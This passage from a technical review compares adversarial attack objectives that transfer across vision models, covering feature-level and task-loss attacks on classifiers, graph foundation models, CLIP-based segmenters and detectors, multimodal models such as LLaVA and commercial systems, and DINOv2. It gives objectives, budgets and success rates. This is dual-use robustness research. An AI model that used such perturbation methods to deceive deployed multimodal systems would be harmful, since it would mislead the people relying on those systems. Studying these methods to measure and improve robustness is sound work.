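The proxies steer the answers towards the wanted class under both objectives. In Test 1, the wanted class received 7.3% of the images under cross-entropy and 32.5% under FDA. If the errors had spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, it would have received about 2% and 4.5%.

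The third row of the table shows that missing classes are not the main reason for cross-entropy's poor results. In those eight pairs, the surrogates have the attack's target class, so the loss is well defined, yet only 3.1% of the attacks succeeded. This fits with targeted attacks being generally hard to transfer. FDA may also have benefited from tuning, because the researchers chose the layers that transferred best between their own surrogates. They ran both attacks for only ten steps, so the results don't show whether cross-entropy would do as well as FDA in a longer run.

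Errors were more common on Places365 under both objectives. The targets there classify images into 365 classes, many of them similar, and the surrogates' finer labels may also have helped the attacks.

### When a proxy fails

A strong entry in the matrix does not guarantee success. These are some of the pairs from Test 1, all of which had strong correspondences, with their targeted success rates in per cent.

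| Wanted class | Proxy | Cross-entropy | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Beetle | Other insects | 8.1 | 32.0 |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Clothing | Musical instrument | 8.0 | 8.9 |

The boat perturbations still caused errors in 59.9% of images, but hardly any of those errors were "large vehicle". One possible explanation is that the target classifies boats as large vehicles only because it has no boat class. The matrix would look the same if the features were really similar. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that a strong correspondence is necessary but not sufficient. They attacked only strongly matched pairs, so their results support only the claim that it is not sufficient.

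The starting image matters too. With lizards as the proxy, FDA turned 84% of the monkeys into "snake" but only 32% of the clothing.

An attacker who can send more queries can use the perturbation as a starting point. In one case from Test 2, the attack aimed for the class mustelids (weasels, otters and similar animals) and used monkeys as the proxy. FDA alone succeeded 24% of the time, and refining its perturbations with up to 1,000 queries per image raised this to 81%. The success rate was 55% when the queries started from cross-entropy perturbations and 30% with queries alone.

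### Untargeted attacks on unfamiliar data

*CDTA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies untargeted attacks in which the attacker knows nothing about the target's classes, data or architecture and sends no queries. It adapts an earlier version of FDA, keeping the distance term but dropping the probability term, which needs labels and a separate auxiliary classifier for each class. The resulting objective is fully label-free. It sums the relative feature distance over three intermediate layers and the final output, then subtracts the cosine similarity between the final outputs for the clean and altered images.

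Li and colleagues also trained their own surrogate without labels, building on SimSiam. SimSiam makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph and trains an encoder to give them similar features. To encourage the encoder to balance its use of shape and texture, Li and colleagues left out alterations that strongly affect colour, such as conversion to greyscale, and filtered out fine detail during training.

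The targets were 16 classifiers, four architectures trained on each of four datasets: comic books, flowers, birds and food. Li and colleagues trained them from scratch, so weights inherited from ImageNet can't explain the transfer. The next table gives average success rates in per cent with a budget of 16. The task-loss attacks used the surrogate's own prediction as the label, and SSP is the later version of NRDM.

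| Attack | Surrogate's training | Comics | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM (task loss) | ImageNet labels | 38.5 | 17.5 | 22.3 | 50.7 |
| DIM with translation invariance (task loss) | ImageNet labels | 70.3 | 15.6 | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| Dispersion reduction | ImageNet labels | 45.7 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 46.9 |
| SSP | ImageNet labels | 52.6 | 18.3 | 34.0 | 64.1 |
| CDTA | ImageNet labels | 66.6 | 11.3 | 64.8 | 79.5 |
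| CDTA | SimSiam, no labels | 26.1 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 40.9 |
| CDTA | Li and colleagues' method, no labels | 83.8 | 27.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 |

The most informative comparison is between CDTA and DIM with translation invariance, a task-loss attack, when both use an ImageNet classifier. Both attacks transform the image randomly and apply some form of smoothing. CDTA does better on birds and food, and DIM does better on comics and flowers. Averaged over the four datasets, CDTA leads by only 55.5% to 52.2%, even though it ran for 30 steps of size 4 and DIM ran for ten steps of size 1.6. Maximising the classifier's loss is therefore competitive even when the target uses classes the classifier wasn't trained on.

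The surrogate's training matters more. Replacing the classifier with Li and colleagues' encoder raises CDTA's average from 55.5% to 71.9%. But training without labels doesn't help by itself, since using the ordinary SimSiam encoder lowers the average to 22.9%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to SimSiam's strong image alterations, which they say upset the balance between shape and texture, but they did not measure that balance directly.

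The older label-free attacks have mixed results. SSP beats DIM on all four datasets, but dispersion reduction beats DIM only on comics. Both label-free attacks ran for 100 steps, compared with 20 small steps for DIM. Both also used a ResNet-50, which had been a poor surrogate for SSP in earlier tests.

### Generators trained through features

Recent work on unfamiliar data often uses generators such as LTP and CDA, which need the surrogate only during training, to compute the training objective from its outputs or features.

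*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several generators on classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft types. The classifiers averaged 90.9% accuracy on clean images. CDA, which is trained to maximise a form of classification loss, reduced this to 69.9%. BIA, which is trained to make the surrogate's middle-layer features for the clean and altered images as dissimilar as possible, reduced it to 51.1%.

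The feature objective's 19-point advantage shrinks when the generators improve. Jeong and colleagues added a second training goal that keeps the generator's early layers consistent with a slowly updated copy of the generator, to preserve object outlines so that later layers would concentrate the perturbation there. This goal doesn't change how the attack uses the surrogate, but it lowered accuracy to 54.8% under CDA and 47.1% under BIA, a gap of less than eight points. Much of CDA's weakness therefore came from how its generator learned, and a better generator could fix it without a new attack loss.

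Li and colleagues had found the opposite order. CDA beat two improved versions of BIA on all four of their datasets, with an average success rate of 60%, compared with 53% for the better version. The studies used different datasets and targets, and Li and colleagues also blurred the generated images, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. The order can also depend on the target's task. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, BIA did more damage to detectors, but CDA did slightly more to segmenters.

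*PGA* (2026) gives the attacker even less data, only 4,000 unlabelled images to train both the surrogate and the generator. The images were paintings in one experiment and flowers in another, and the targets were ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The table gives average success rates against nine convolutional networks with a budget of 16. GAPF maximises plain feature distance.

| Generator | Trained on paintings | Trained on flowers |
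|---|---|---|
| CDA | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| GAPF | 56.4 | 46.1 |
| BIA | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| PGA | 62.4 | 64.4 |

Feature objectives do better here, but the comparison puts CDA at a disadvantage. The surrogates for the three older generators were trained with SimSiam, so CDA's classification loss had no real classes to work with. GAPF, which uses feature distance, lost its lead over CDA when the training images were all flowers. The surrogate again made a large difference. With BIA's generator training held fixed, replacing SimSiam with PGA's own surrogate training raised success from 54.2% to 65.4%.

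### A shared representation for different graphs

In all these image experiments, the attacker and target use different models as well as different data. A study of graph models changes only the data. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between them. A graph foundation model is a single pretrained network that works on many graphs, even if their nodes and classes differ.

In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) computed perturbations on one graph and applied them unchanged to others. The source was Cora, a citation network of computer science papers in which the task is to classify each paper by topic. The targets included Citeseer, a similar network with different topics; PubMed, a network of diabetes papers that is less similar to Cora; and graphs from Reddit and Instagram, which are less similar still.

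Two of the attacked models, OFA and ZeroG, handle different topics by turning text into vectors. They place each paper and each topic description in the same space and assign the paper the topic with the most similar vector, so a new list of topics doesn't require a new classification head. The attacker perturbs vectors in this shared space, and success is the fraction of the model's clean accuracy that the attack removes.

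Kumar and Mishra chose perturbations on Cora in two ways, by maximising the task loss and by moving towards a class prototype, a vector that represents one class in the shared space. Prototype matching reached a success of 0.65 on Citeseer, whereas the task-loss perturbation reached only 0.11 with four times the budget. Their explanation is that the direction towards a prototype means much the same on both graphs, while the task-loss direction overfits to the arrangement of Cora's classes.

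Both graphs pass through the same model, so the task-loss perturbation can't have failed by overfitting to a surrogate's weights, a possibility the image experiments could not rule out. It must have overfitted to the source data or classes. The shared model also explains why a perturbation added to internal vectors can transfer here, when Gupta and colleagues' activation attacks mostly failed between separately trained networks.

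Prototype matching uses class information, as FDA does, so its results aren't evidence for label-free attacks. But Kumar and Mishra also tested the direction along which the vectors vary most, which needs no labels. On OFA it reached 0.43 from Cora to PubMed, compared with 0.03 for random perturbations. On ZeroG it reached 0.72 from Cora to Citeseer but had almost no effect on PubMed or Reddit, perhaps partly because ZeroG standardises the papers' vectors for each graph, which cancels any shift they all share.

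The results show a weakness in the shared space, but they don't demonstrate a practical attack because a real attacker would have to edit text or links to produce these vectors. The figure of 0.65 may also reflect a small absolute drop in accuracy. In a related test, the model's clean accuracy on Citeseer was only 27%. If it was the same here, the attack lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

That related test also suggests a way to make a task loss transfer better. Kumar and Mishra kept the objective and budget fixed but restricted the perturbation to the 16 main directions of the shared space. Success on Cora fell from 0.76 to 0.51, while success on PubMed rose from 0.06 (no better than random) to 0.22.

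## Attacking models built on CLIP: segmentation loss against encoder features

The two graphs in Kumar and Mishra's study passed through one shared model, which helped perturbations carry over from one graph to the other. Many vision systems are similarly connected because their developers start from the same public image encoder.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one of the most widely reused encoders. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Training on captioned images from the web raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its caption, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. A user can then choose any list of classes and classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

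Developers reuse CLIP mainly for this flexibility. An open-vocabulary detector or segmenter uses CLIP's features to recognise classes that had no boxes or outlines in its training data. Systems such as LLaVA pass CLIP's image features to a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. Reusing the encoder also saves developers from training their own on web-scale data.

### Patch Representation Misalignment

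Hu and colleagues designed a label-free attack for this situation and called it Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM). It uses only the image encoder. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 divides the image into square patches and computes a list of features, called a token, for each patch at every layer. One extra token, the class token, represents the whole image. With f for a token's clean features and f' for its features after the attack, PRM changes the pixels to

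minimise the sum, over all layers and tokens, of (f · f') / (‖f‖ ‖f'‖)

Each term is a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, and a 224-pixel image gives 196 patches and one class token, so the sum has 2,364 terms. In a convolutional encoder, each position in the feature grid takes the place of a patch. Like NRDM, PRM starts from random noise because its gradient is zero at the clean image.

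Two changes to a feature vector can move it the same distance but affect its cosine similarity with the original differently. Suppose a patch has the features (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Doubling the vector to (6, 8) moves it a distance of 5 but leaves the cosine at 1. Rotating it by 60 degrees also moves it a distance of 5, but lowers the cosine to 0.5. The two changes score equally under NRDM, which maximises L2 distance, but only the second counts under PRM.

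Hu and colleagues chose the angle because CLIP's training also compares images and captions by cosine. The encoder's design is another reason to use the angle. Before each attention or feed-forward step, CLIP's transformer subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. This layer normalisation cancels any change in the features' length, so part of NRDM's distortion may disappear before the next step. The cancellation is incomplete because a skip connection also carries the unnormalised features forward.

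The attack treats patches separately because the attacker doesn't know which parts of the image matter to the target's task. When an attack measures distance over a whole layer, a few patches with large features can dominate the total. PRM instead gives a patch of sky the same weight as a patch showing a dog.

The attack covers all of CLIP's layers because the target models use CLIP in different ways. SAN, one of the segmenters tested, uses features from only certain layers, while some captioning systems use CLIP's features as prompts for another large model. An attack on a single layer might miss the features that a particular target uses. Hu and colleagues also suggest that attacking many layers is somewhat like attacking several surrogates.

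### Two segmentation losses as baselines

The study compares PRM with two task-loss attacks and two older label-free ones. The task-loss attacks maximise the training losses of SAN and DeOP, two open-vocabulary segmenters with ViT-B/16 encoders, and need the correct class of every pixel. The older label-free attacks are NRDM and dispersion reduction, which makes the features more uniform. Hu and colleagues ran these two older attacks on the same CLIP encoders as PRM, a ViT-B/16 and the large convolutional network ConvNeXt-L.

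All the attacks had a budget of 8, ran for 250 steps and randomly rescaled the image by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. The shared step count makes them easier to compare than earlier attacks, which ran for different numbers of steps. The targets were more than 20 models: eleven segmenters (some in several sizes), six detectors and three captioning systems, two of which also answered questions.

The table shows eight of the results. The label-free attacks in it use CLIP ViT-B/16. Segmentation scores are mIoU on Pascal Context, detection scores are AP50 for the classes the detectors were trained on, caption scores are CIDEr, and question-answering scores are accuracy in per cent.

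| Target | No attack | SAN loss | DeOP loss | Dispersion reduction | NRDM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg (ViT-B), segmentation | 57.4 | 38.8 | 19.3 | 54.3 | 33.5 | 6.6 |
| FC-CLIP (ConvNeXt-L), segmentation | 57.0 | 47.3 | 44.6 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 24.8 |
| Detic, detection | 51.1 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 47.5 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| CORA, detection | 36.8 | 26.3 | 19.8 | 31.9 | 23.0 | 7.1 |
| CapDec, captions | 92.4 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 40.6 |
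| LLaVA, captions | 106.9 | 100.7 | 101.1 | 105.0 | 101.1 | 57.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, questions | 31.9 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 28.3 | 20.8 |
| LLaVA, questions | 54.1 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 37.6 |

With the ViT-B/16 surrogate, PRM did more damage than every other transferred attack on every target. Using only a public encoder and no labels, it reduced SAN to 6.1 mIoU. The white-box attack, which maximised SAN's own loss with access to the whole model and the correct labels, reduced it to 7.1.

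That result also suggests that the SAN baseline was weak, because a good white-box attack should reduce a segmenter's accuracy to almost zero. A loss summed over pixels can keep rising on pixels that are already wrong, which doesn't lower accuracy any further. Earlier published attacks address the special difficulties of pixel-by-pixel prediction, and PRM's patch-by-patch design is partly based on them. But the baselines used the plain training losses, so the comparison is between a refined feature objective and unrefined task losses.

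### Label-free attacks at both ends of the ranking

The older label-free attacks did no better than the segmentation losses. On the detectors' training classes, the SAN loss did more damage than NRDM on five of the six detectors and more than dispersion reduction on all six. The DeOP loss did more damage than both older attacks on all six. Average AP50 over the six detectors was 51.5 without an attack, 47.9 under dispersion reduction, 40.8 under NRDM, 40.0 under the SAN loss, 38.8 under the DeOP loss and 19.0 under PRM.

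The SAN loss also beat NRDM on captions for all three systems and on questions for both, though sometimes by less than half a point. A segmentation loss has little obvious connection to writing captions, so these results are evidence against the idea that an output-level attack works only on its own task. The strongest and weakest attacks on the detectors were both label-free, so avoiding labels is not enough to make an attack transfer.

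Three things help explain why the baselines did well. SAN and DeOP contain CLIP-type encoders, so their loss gradients pass through features similar to those of the targets. Their losses cover every pixel and can push features in many more directions than a classifier's loss can. The attacks also used the true pixel labels, which a real attacker would not normally have.

On average, attacks using the DeOP segmentation loss were more effective against the detectors than those using the SAN segmentation loss, but they had little effect on captions. CapDec's captions scored slightly higher under the DeOP attack than on clean images (93.1 compared with 92.4).

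Changing the surrogate can also reverse the ranking of the objectives. When NRDM used ConvNeXt-L instead of ViT-B/16, its average on the detectors fell from 40.8 to 37.6, below the averages for both segmentation losses. PRM's average fell from 19.0 to 14.9. No task-loss attack used a ConvNeXt-L surrogate, so the objectives can't be compared fairly on that encoder.

### How the older attacks changed

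NRDM and dispersion reduction performed much better against detectors in their original studies, where both attacked one middle layer of VGG-16. Hu and colleagues applied them to all the layers of CLIP encoders at once. For NRDM, this meant summing L2 distances from layers whose features may have very different sizes, so the layers with the largest features could dominate the sum.

The original NRDM left RetinaNet with 42% of its clean score at a budget of 8, while the adapted version on ViT-B/16 left Detic with 80%. The detectors and test images differ, but the gap is large enough to make the original VGG-16 attack worth running on the CLIP-based targets, which the study did not do. Its results show that PRM beats the adapted versions, but they are weaker evidence that it beats the published attacks.

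The study's description of dispersion reduction also conflicts with its printed formula. The text correctly describes the attack as reducing the standard deviation of the features, but the printed loss has a minus sign in front of the standard deviation. Minimising that loss, as the study does with its other losses, would increase the spread. If the code matches the printed formula, the baseline did the opposite of the attack that Lu and colleagues proposed. The minus sign could also be a misprint, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

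Even with the correct sign, dispersion reduction may be a poor fit for transformers. Layer normalisation restores the spread of a token's features, so flattening them uniformly does not change the input to the next attention or feed-forward step. VGG-16 has no such normalisation, which may partly explain why the attack worked better there.

### Which parts of PRM matter

Hu and colleagues tested partial versions of PRM on seven segmentation targets with images from COCO-Stuff, a dataset with a class label for each pixel. The table below combines these results with their main results, which cover the same targets and images. The averages come from the published scores. All the attacks used random rescaling.

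| Attack | Surrogate | Average mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.0 |
| Dispersion reduction, all layers | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.3 |
| NRDM, all layers | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 42.3 |
| SAN loss | SAN | 41.2 |
| PRM, class tokens only | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 38.7 |
| DeOP loss | DeOP | 37.0 |
| PRM | ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet | 36.8 |
| PRM, last layer only | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 31.8 |
| PRM, one cosine for each whole layer | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 30.1 |
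| PRM, sixth layer only | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 26.1 |
| PRM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 19.9 |

Replacing NRDM's distance with a single cosine for each whole layer lowers the average from 42.3 to 30.1. Computing a separate cosine for each token lowers it by another 10 points. These two changes contribute about equally and together account for the whole difference between NRDM and PRM.

Attacking all the layers helps less than using PRM instead of NRDM. PRM on the sixth layer alone leaves only 26.1 mIoU, far less than NRDM leaves when it attacks every layer. The earlier advice to attack a middle layer therefore works fairly well for the transformer, though attacking all the layers works better. With ConvNeXt-L, attacking only the last layer worked better than attacking only the early layer tested as the middle one.

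Attacking only the class tokens does much less damage. Segmenters label each part of the image, so they rely on the patch tokens, which this attack affects only indirectly.

Random rescaling was important to the older attacks too. Without it, NRDM lowered the average mIoU only to 50.2, about three points below the clean score. But when Naseer and colleagues added momentum and random resizing to the original NRDM, its transfer between classifiers hardly changed. Rescaling may matter more here because the CLIP-based targets process images at several resolutions.

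The study's figures for PRM without rescaling are less reliable. Six of the seven scores are identical, to two decimal places, to those for PRM on the last layer with rescaling. At least one of the two sets was probably copied by mistake, so the last-layer figure in the table may also be wrong.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives independent evidence for attacking the angle between features rather than their distance, and patch features rather than the class token. They attacked the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 4, using only the encoder's output features. The captions scored 115.5 without an attack. Maximising the Euclidean distance between clean and altered patch features lowered the score to 39.6, while minimising their cosine similarity lowered it to 7.1. A cosine attack on the class token alone lowered it to 25.5.

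On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, an attack based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduced accuracy to 33.2%, while one based on cosine similarity reduced it to 38.4% at the same budget. This contradicts Mei and colleagues' conclusion that cosine similarity was the best measure in every test. Its advantage is large for captioning but less certain for question answering.

### How much is due to CLIP

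Replacing the CLIP encoder in PRM with the table's classification-trained encoder, which has the same architecture, raises the average remaining mIoU from 19.9 to 36.8. PRM is then still more effective than the SAN loss, but only slightly more effective than the DeOP loss. Because SAN and DeOP still use CLIP-type encoders, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

Using CLIP as the encoder strengthens PRM much more than NRDM. NRDM reduced mIoU to 42.3 with the CLIP encoder and to 44.4 with the classification-trained one. PRM removed 3.1 times as many mIoU points as NRDM with CLIP, and 1.9 times as many with the classification-trained encoder. This fits Hu and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP's training puts more of an image's meaning into the direction of its features. Layer normalisation can't explain the difference, because both transformers use it.

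The ablation changes the training data as well as the training objective. The CLIP encoder learned from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, while the classifier learned from the much smaller ImageNet. The CLIP encoder's advantage as a surrogate could therefore come from more varied data rather than from training on captions. A further test with ConvNeXt-L shows that training on labels does not by itself make a surrogate worse. PRM reduced average mIoU to 11.2 with the CLIP version and to 10.8 after that version was further trained on ImageNet labels, but only to 31.1 with a network trained solely on ImageNet.

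Shared weights are another possible explanation. FC-CLIP keeps its CLIP encoder frozen, so running PRM on the same encoder is close to a white-box attack on most of the target. PRM on the ConvNeXt-L CLIP encoder reduced the ConvNeXt-L version of FC-CLIP to 0.6 mIoU. Hu and colleagues mark the targets that share the surrogate's architecture, but not those that share its exact weights.

Shared weights cannot be the whole explanation. Five of the seven targets have convolutional encoders, which cannot share weights with a ViT. On those five, mIoU averaged 22.5 after PRM from the CLIP ViT-B/16, compared with 39.3 after PRM from the classification-trained ViT. PRM also substantially reduced the scores of the captioning systems, none of which used the same encoder architecture as either surrogate. The encoders seem to share weaknesses because they had similar training.

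With ConvNeXt-L as the surrogate, PRM hurt detection more on classes the detectors had not been trained to detect, which is further evidence that the targets depend on CLIP's features. The detectors kept 14% of their clean score on these classes and 29% on the classes they had been trained to detect. A detector has to rely more on what CLIP learned from captions to detect a class it wasn't trained on.

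Not every encoder has these weaknesses. Mei and colleagues made perturbations on an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 with a budget of 8 and tested them on versions of LLaVA whose CLIP encoders had been adversarially trained. The attack had almost no effect on one version, whose captions scored 100.4, against 102.4 on clean images. Qwen-VL, which uses a larger CLIP encoder, also lost only about 5% of its score at a budget of 16. This attack used one encoder's output and no random rescaling, so it may have overfitted more than PRM did.

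CLIP is also a poor surrogate for some models built without it. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack designed for CLIP on SAM2, which outlines any object that a user points to or encloses in a box. The attack's success rate was between 2.2% and 5.1% on three datasets. DarkLLM's own attack, trained with a feature objective on CLIP and a segmentation loss on earlier SAM models, reached 19.2% to 30.9%. The change of surrogate, the task loss or both could explain the difference.

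### Losses for captions and answers

The SAN and DeOP baselines test segmentation losses. Mei and colleagues ran a similar comparison with captioning and question-answering losses, all on LLaVA-1.5. The task-loss attacks had access to the whole model, while the label-free attack had access only to its image encoder. Because the surrogate and target have the same weights, the comparison isolates transfer between tasks, but it does not test transfer to an unknown model.

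The table shows LLaVA's performance under attack with a budget of 4. Caption scores are CIDEr, and the other two columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Objective | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions | OK-VQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Captioning loss | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2 loss | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA loss | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Label-free attack on the encoder | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

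The label-free attack did more damage than any task loss transferred from another dataset. The question-answering losses were more damaging on their own questions, because they could push the model away from the correct answer. Transfer was incomplete even between the two question sets, as the VQAv2 attack left 41.7% accuracy on OK-VQA, nearly three times as much as OK-VQA's own loss did.

The captioning loss carried over better. It reduced OK-VQA accuracy to 25.7%, close to the label-free attack's 21.9%, and on each question set it lowered accuracy more than the other set's loss did. A caption mentions several things in a photograph, while an answer may be a single word, so the captioning loss probably affects more of the visual features. The range of content a task loss covers may matter more than whether the two tasks are nominally the same.

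The label-free attack also beat the simpler form of the captioning-loss attack at captioning. A stronger white-box version of the captioning-loss attack, which makes several attempts per image, did better than the label-free attack and lowered the caption score to 3.1. It took almost 42 hours on the full dataset, while the label-free attack took 8.5 hours. The label-free attack needs much less computation because it doesn't pass gradients through the language model.

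The sample images suggest that the two objectives also cause different kinds of error. Captions often keep some of the original subject or sentence structure after a task-loss attack, but are more often about something unrelated after an encoder attack. This is consistent with the earlier finding that feature attacks push the correct label further down a classifier's ranking.

Mei and colleagues also prove that a change in the features must reach the language model's input. If a linear layer W connects the encoder to the language model, then

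change in the language model's input ≥ (smallest singular value of W) × (feature distortion)

They measured the smallest singular value in LLaVA-1.5 as about 0.6. A layer with no zero singular values discards no directions, unlike a classifier's head. This is a lower limit, unlike the bound by Nern and colleagues, but it applies to the language model's input and does not guarantee a wrong answer. The proof also assumes a single linear layer, while LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a non-linear step between them.

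### Why question answering suffers less

Encoder attacks consistently do less damage to question answering than to captioning. With the ViT-B/16 surrogate, PRM left LLaVA with 53% of its caption score but 70% of its question-answering accuracy. The other label-free attacks lowered question-answering accuracy by less than four points on either system.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the models can often guess an answer from the wording of the question. For example, a model that has learned which colour bananas usually are can say what colour a banana is without using the image. Measurements by Mei and colleagues point the same way. LLaVA gave slightly less attention to the image when answering questions than when writing captions (an average of 0.08 compared with 0.10), and more to the instructions (0.47 compared with 0.35). However, attention is only an indirect sign of what a model relies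 on.

A comparison between question sets is more convincing. At a budget of 4, the encoder attack lowered accuracy by an average of 45% on VQAv2 and 76% on TextVQA across three models. TextVQA questions are about writing in the image, such as the name on a sign, so their wording gives less help with the answer.

Question-answering models are not robust in general. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA through its task loss, with full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8. Their strongest attack reduced accuracy to zero on four question sets, including VQAv2. Using the correct answers allowed the attack to overcome whatever the model could guess from the question, which attacks on the encoder alone are not designed to do.

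Adversarially training the encoder on web-scale images and captions can reduce the damage. In tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA kept an average caption score of 41.6 with such an encoder, compared with 1.1 with an ordinary CLIP encoder of the same size under the same strong attack. The tests used task-loss attacks, so they don't measure resistance to PRM, but they show that the choice of encoder affects the safety of the whole system.

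### Multimodal models in 2026

Encoder-level attacks still work on the commercial multimodal models of 2026. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three CLIP encoders as surrogates and aligned an image's features with those of a chosen image and its description. The average success rate was 77.1% against ten such models at a budget of 16, and 47.7% against six of them at a budget of 8. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used a feature objective on a more varied set of encoders and reached up to 93% without querying the commercial models.

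## One DINOv2 encoder with several task heads

Most of the CLIP comparisons changed both the surrogate and the objective. The one on LLaVA changed only the objective, but all its tasks used the same large language model.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) froze one encoder and trained two small heads on it, one to classify photographs and one to segment them. All the attacks used the same encoder, optimiser and amount of distortion, so differences in damage should come from their objectives.

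Meta released DINOv2 in 2023 after training it on 142 million photographs without labels. A student network is given one altered version of a photograph and trained to match a teacher network's output for another version. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. This training didn't use classification or segmentation, so neither task's loss starts with an obvious advantage.

### Two objectives at equal distortion

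For classification, the task-loss attack changes the pixels to

minimise p(predicted class | x') − p(most likely other class | x')

If the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 and "cow" 0.06, the gap is 0.84. The prediction changes once the gap falls below zero. This objective uses the model's own prediction on the clean image instead of the true label.

The label-free attack ignores the head. With f for the encoder's features and μ for their average over a set of training images, it changes the pixels to

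minimise cos( f(x') − μ, f(x) − μ )

Subtracting the average features removes what all images share. Suppose the average is (10, 0), and the attack moves an image's features from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine between the original and attacked features is 0.98, as if almost nothing had changed. After subtraction they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1. In practice this step helped only slightly. On DINOv2 it lowered classification accuracy after the attack from 0.4% to 0.2%, and the largest gain on the four encoders tested was three percentage points.

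Pulfer and colleagues applied the objective to the class token, the patch tokens or both. PRM also attacks the angle between features, but it compares each patch separately at every layer, while this attack uses only the last layer. The published algorithm starts at the clean image, where the gradient of this objective is zero, so rounding errors or an unmentioned random start must have determined the direction of the first step.

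All the attacks ran for 50 steps, with no pixel allowed to move by more than 8. Attacks with the same limit can still differ in their typical change, so the researchers also fixed the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) at 40 decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / average squared change per pixel value)

A PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. If every pixel moved by the full 8 levels, the PSNR would be about 30 dB, so these perturbations are much weaker than the limit alone suggests.

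### Classification and segmentation

To compare damage across tasks, Pulfer and colleagues measure each attack against the task's own loss:

relative efficiency = 100 × (clean score − score under this attack) / (clean score − score under the task's own loss)

Relative efficiency is 0% for an attack with no effect and 100% for one that does as much damage as maximising the task's own loss. The table gives classification accuracy and segmentation mIoU on PASCAL VOC for two sizes of DINOv2, with relative efficiency in brackets.

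| Attack | ViT-S, classification | ViT-S, segmentation | ViT-B, classification | ViT-B, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) | 0.0 (100%) | 14.1 (93%) |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) | 43.9 (55%) | 8.9 (100%) |
| Features, class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) | 11.8 (88%) | 23.5 (80%) |
| Features, patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) | 0.0 (100%) | 7.5 (102%) |
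| Features, both | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) | 2.1 (98%) | 11.8 (96%) |

On each of the two tasks, attacking the patch tokens does nearly as much damage as attacking that task's own loss. On ViT-S, for example, it lowers segmentation mIoU by 69.8 points, compared with 72.2 for the segmentation loss. The paper reports the mIoU under the segmentation-loss attack on ViT-S as 9.2 in one table and 11.8 in another, so gaps of two or three points may mean little.

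Maximising the segmentation loss leaves over 40% of classifications correct, but maximising the classification loss does most of the possible damage to segmentation. Pulfer and colleagues' conclusion that task-loss attacks carry over poorly to other tasks therefore fits the first attack but not the second.

A segmenter's loss can reach far more feature directions than a classifier's, so one would expect the opposite asymmetry from the number of directions alone.

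One reason is that if a segmenter outlines a horse perfectly but labels it "cow", mIoU counts every pixel of the horse as wrong. In six sample images in the supplement, the classification attack mostly left the outlines intact and changed the class inside them. Both tasks also involve labelling the same kinds of object, so changing how the encoder represents a horse can cause errors in both heads.

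The design of the segmentation head may add to this. In later experiments, Pulfer and colleagues joined the class token to every patch token before segmenting. If they did the same here, corrupting the class token would affect every pixel's label.

An attack can increase a segmentation loss without changing the image's overall class, because it can get background labelled as furniture or give neighbouring patches different wrong labels. The segmentation attack left the classifier's answer unchanged on three of the six sample images. More available feature directions may therefore make a task loss transfer worse, because the attack can find changes that harm only its own task.

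### Which features to attack

The choice of which features to attack can matter more than avoiding the task loss. On ViT-B, the classification loss harms segmentation more than the label-free attack on the class token does (93% compared with 80%).

The patch-token attack also damages classification more than the class-token attack does, although it changes the class token less. In a further test on ViT-S, the class-token attack reduced the cosine between the clean and altered class tokens to −0.8 and left 7.5% of classifications correct. The patch-token attack reduced the cosine only to −0.3 but left just 0.1% correct. The classification head may also use patch tokens, which could explain the difference. Either way, which token an attack distorts most does not reliably predict the damage.

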